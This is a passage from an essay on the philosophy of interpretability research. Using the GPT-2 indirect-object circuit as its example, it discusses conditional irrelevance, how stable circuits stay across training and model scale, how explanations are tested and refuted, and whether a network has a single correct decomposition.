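Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with autoencoders, which turn activations into a set of units and then reconstruct the activations from them. Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for speech and another for music. Someone could mix the two units reversibly and undo the mixing just before the reconstruction. The reconstruction would be exactly as good, but each unit would respond to both speech and music. Requiring only a few units to be active at a time favors some versions over others, but it doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

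Hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. To narrow the class, researchers need data in which the relevant concepts vary separately. If all the film reviews in a dataset were positive and all the restaurant reviews negative, researchers could not tell whether a unit responded to sentiment or topic.

How precisely researchers must recover a model's concepts depends on what they want to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying text requires recovering the concepts only up to a linear remixing. Steering the model requires finding the right subspace, and editing its knowledge requires finding the individual coordinates.

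Researchers can choose the layer, the type of map and the number of coordinates in advance. After training the map, they can repeat the procedure with a rival algorithm and with a network whose weights are random. If these controls match just as well, the original match is no evidence for the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the model's outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer. The second standard is stricter, but it still requires a map from steps to activations. A step such as "drop the repeated name" is described in words, so to compare it with the network, someone has to decide which activations count as dropping a name.

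The copying claim does fairly well here because its map is simple. The components are whole heads, and the names are ordinary tokens. Wang and colleagues also didn't use a trained map when they checked that the heads' weights copy names.

### When lower-level details stop mattering

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, asks when someone can explain an effect in higher-level terms without losing anything relevant. His answer is conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect, X the higher-level variables and Y the lower-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

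- some interventions on X change E;
- some interventions on Y change E; and
- once X is fixed, no intervention on Y that is compatible with the value of X changes E.

A gas nearly meets this condition. Changing how its molecules move can change its pressure, but almost never does if its volume and temperature stay the same. Volume and temperature therefore give nearly all the information relevant to its pressure.

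The small XOR network from earlier shows how to check the condition exactly. Its score is y = 3h1 − 4h2, and its answer is 1 if the score is above 0.5. On real inputs, h1 is 0, 1 or 2, and h2 is 0, 0.5 or 1.5. Suppose h1 represents OR, so that it counts as 1 whether its activation is 1 or 2. Changing the activation from 1 to 2 then leaves the higher-level variable the same:

| h2 | Score when h1 = 1 | Score when h1 = 2 | Answer in both cases |
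|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The change always alters the score without altering the answer, so conditional irrelevance depends on what someone wants to explain, as Woodward emphasises. It also depends on the range of values considered. If an experimenter set h1 to 2.3, which no input produces, and h2 to 1.5, the score would be 0.9 and the answer would change.

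The condition also counts against the rival reading of h1 as AND, even though that reading fits every ordinary run. On the AND reading, h1 counts as 0 whether its activation is 0 or 1. But when h2 is 0.5, these two activations give scores of −2 and 1, which lead to different answers.

Multiple realisation requires only that some different lower-level states give the same higher-level value. Woodward's conditional irrelevance is much stronger, because it requires that no difference between states with the same higher-level value affects the result. Multiple realisation therefore doesn't show by itself that a higher-level explanation can leave out the lower-level details.

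For indirect objects, an adequate higher-level account has to include position as well as which name is repeated. The repeated name alone fails the condition, because altering the position signal affects the model's preference even when that name stays the same. A direct test of this account would swap activations between sentences that have the same names in the same positions but mention different places and objects. The preferred name should stay the same, but the size of the logit difference probably wouldn't, so the account may explain which name the model prefers without explaining how strongly.

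Woodward accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. He allows a weaker version in which the details matter only in rare cases, or the condition holds over a large interval. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the original sentences wrong, so the weaker version may be enough to explain its usual success, but not its errors. Woodward thinks facts about neurons probably matter to many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are fixed, and that the better explanation then includes both. His view suggests that the best explanation of a wrong name may likewise combine the algorithm with details about particular heads.

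He argues that if the details are conditionally irrelevant, the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one, even if someone could write the lower-level one out. He doesn't claim that it is better, so he doesn't have to compare an economic explanation of share prices with one in terms of particle physics that nobody can produce.

The condition also clarifies Ayonrinde and Jaburi's concession that low-level explanations may be hard or impossible to turn into higher-level ones. This can happen when every coarser description leaves out something that matters. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who call such extreme sensitivity to detail "model chaos". If the physical world were like that, they say, engineers would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. Researchers can't assume that every behaviour of a large network is free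 of this problem.

### Does the algorithm outlast its components?

A circuit describes one set of weights, and further training changes those weights. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects circuits by extracting them for four tasks at 154 points during training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each point, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

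In the indirect object task, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, while the models were learning the task or just before. Some heads later performed their original function more weakly, but the models still did the task as well as before. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the overall algorithm stayed the same even when different heads implemented it, and that it was similar in models of very different sizes. The circuits could change considerably late in training, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

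Whether two models use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name and so make the model perform worse. Tigges and colleagues call heads of this type copy suppression heads, and found that they help in Pythia. Both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often. Both models fit the description "output the name that occurs once", but only GPT-2 small fits "copy the right name in spite of the suppression heads".

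Researchers could make almost any algorithm look stable by describing it vaguely enough. They should therefore fix the level of detail first, and make it specific enough to rule out at least one plausible way of doing the task. They can then test whether the description holds for the same explanandum, on the same inputs, across several training stages, random seeds and model sizes.

More recent evidence is mixed. The best-matched pairs of heads across GPT-2 copies trained from different seeds came from similar layers, and Sun and Toneva found similar interpretations within model families but not between them. Xu's finding that Pythia 1B did slightly better without its name movers is harder to reconcile with the results of Tigges and colleagues. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they selected heads and measured performance differently, but it is not yet established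 that name movers copy the name in language models in general.

Tigges and colleagues studied only the initial training on text, and a circuit from that stage may not survive the further training that companies usually do before releasing a model. At present, researchers have to check stability case by case. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope for a mathematical theory of training that would relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. They are optimistic partly because some behaviours recur across very different networks. If such a theory could predict which algorithms recur, researchers would have a reason to expect stability before testing for it.

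### Predictions that played no part in the search

A circuit that fits the sentences researchers used to find it has passed only an easy test. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes accuracy from fruitfulness. If E is an explanation, then

accuracy = probability of the data used to make E, given E

fruitfulness = probability of data not available at the time, given E.

The two can differ because researchers can rescue an explanation by adding exceptions to it. The paper therefore also recommends explanations that are hard to vary. It scores an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and calls it hard to vary if no small change improves the score. Suppose an explanation assigns 99% probability to each of its predictions and gets one sentence wrong. The mistake lowers its score by about 6.6 bits. Adding the clause "except in sentence 37" would make the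 explanation fit all the data, but if the clause adds 15 bits of complexity, the score falls by at least a further 8.4 bits.

The same paper describes a case in which accuracy was not enough to choose between two explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same kind of algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. To decide between them, researchers would need an input or an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, because more data of the kind that both already fit would not help.

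The copying claim has passed one new test by correctly predicting that repeating the recipient's name would cause errors, but the errors were easy to guess without knowing the circuit. A harder test would use sentences for which accounts based on names and on positions predict different mistakes.

### Refuting takes less than establishing

The six conditions apply when a finding at one level is meant to *support* a general claim at another. Constraining such a claim, by refuting it or limiting its range, requires much less.

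One generalisation about GPT-2 small is that it names the recipient of a gift in any simple sentence about two people. The circuit suggests a possible exception, because a network that detects repeated names might fail when both names are repeated. A researcher tries such sentences and finds that the model often gives the wrong name. These errors refute the generalisation even if the account of the circuit that led to them is mistaken. The refutation required a fixed explanandum and an input within the stated range, but not an alignment map, conditional irrelevance or stability.

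The counterexample has to be a real input, though. If ablating a head makes the model answer "John", the result shows how the model behaves with that head damaged. It refutes a claim about ordinary text only if some text puts the model in a similar state.

Evidence about circuits can also refute a claim about *why* a model succeeds. For example, altering the position signal in GPT-2 small leaves the words and grammar of the sentence unchanged, so its effect counts strongly against the claim that the model finds the recipient purely from grammar, without using repetition. Unlike a counterexample, this kind of refutation depends on having interpreted the signal correctly.

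Establishing a generalisation about behaviour is harder because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every possible input. No such proof exists for how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. The circuit is evidence that the model will succeed on similar new sentences, to the extent that those sentences engage the same heads in the same way.

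Behaviour can also refute a claim about a circuit more easily than it can confirm one. The circuit of 26 heads seldom reproduces the model's wrong answers, which refutes the claim that it explains everything the model does with these sentences. But even if the circuit matched all of the model's answers, researchers would have to rule out other mechanisms that give the same answers before concluding that the model computes them as the circuit does.

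### One correct decomposition or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations at different levels compete. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, suggest that explanations at the same level usually do, while those at different levels need not. For example, a lightning strike and a discarded match are competing explanations of a bushfire, because it is unlikely that both started it. But an explanation that cites lightning is compatible with one that cites the effect of climate change on extreme weather. Robertson and Wilson leave open whether levels exist independently of people's interests. Some contributors to their volume think they do, others tie levels to the purposes of explanation, and Potochnik would abandon the levels framework.

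A similar disagreement arises about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". They argue that there is only one, and that interpretability aims to extract it. Yet they also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. Guaranteeing that a system is safe, for example, requires more precision than making a crude change to its behaviour. These views are compatible if the network has one underlying structure that people can describe more or less precisely.

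Pluralists deny that there is a single correct way to divide the network into parts. They consider a division good if it helps people predict the network's behaviour or intervene on it. Woodward's condition limits which divisions qualify. Researchers choose which effect to explain according to their purpose, but whether a set of higher-level variables captures everything that matters to that effect depends on the network.

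Nanda and colleagues (2025) give purposes an even larger role. They recommend judging interpretability methods by their performance on measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the type of text changed. This is a good reply if someone wants to use a method more widely than they have tested it, but if the measured task is itself the goal, success on it may be enough.

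When two explanations conflict, only those who believe in one correct decomposition must say that at least one of the explanations is wrong or incomplete, even if both have passed every test so far. They must also explain what further evidence could decide between the two. If no possible intervention could, it is unclear what makes one of them correct.

Pluralists must first check whether the explanations answer the same question. "The network outputs the name that occurs once" and "the S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries" don't conflict, because the first describes a rule and the second describes how the network carries it out. But suppose one researcher says the S-inhibition heads transmit only the repeated name, and another says they also transmit its position. These accounts predict different results when someone alters the position signal, so they can't both be true, whatever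 purpose each serves. The experiment favoured the second account. If a pluralist answered that each was right "at its own level", neither could be tested.

A conflict can also arise over a single output. Suppose that the three-step algorithm predicts "Mary" for a sentence, but GPT-2 small gives "John" a higher probability. Those who believe in one correct decomposition must treat the algorithm as at best an approximation and look for something more accurate. Pluralists can keep using it for the sentences where it works, but must admit that it is wrong about this one. The whole network has priority over the algorithm because running the network produces "John", so a reductionist can say that the lower level always has priority if "the lower level" means the whole network. A circuit doesn't have this priority, because it is also a simplification, and if it also predicts "Mary", it is just as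 wrong as the algorithm.
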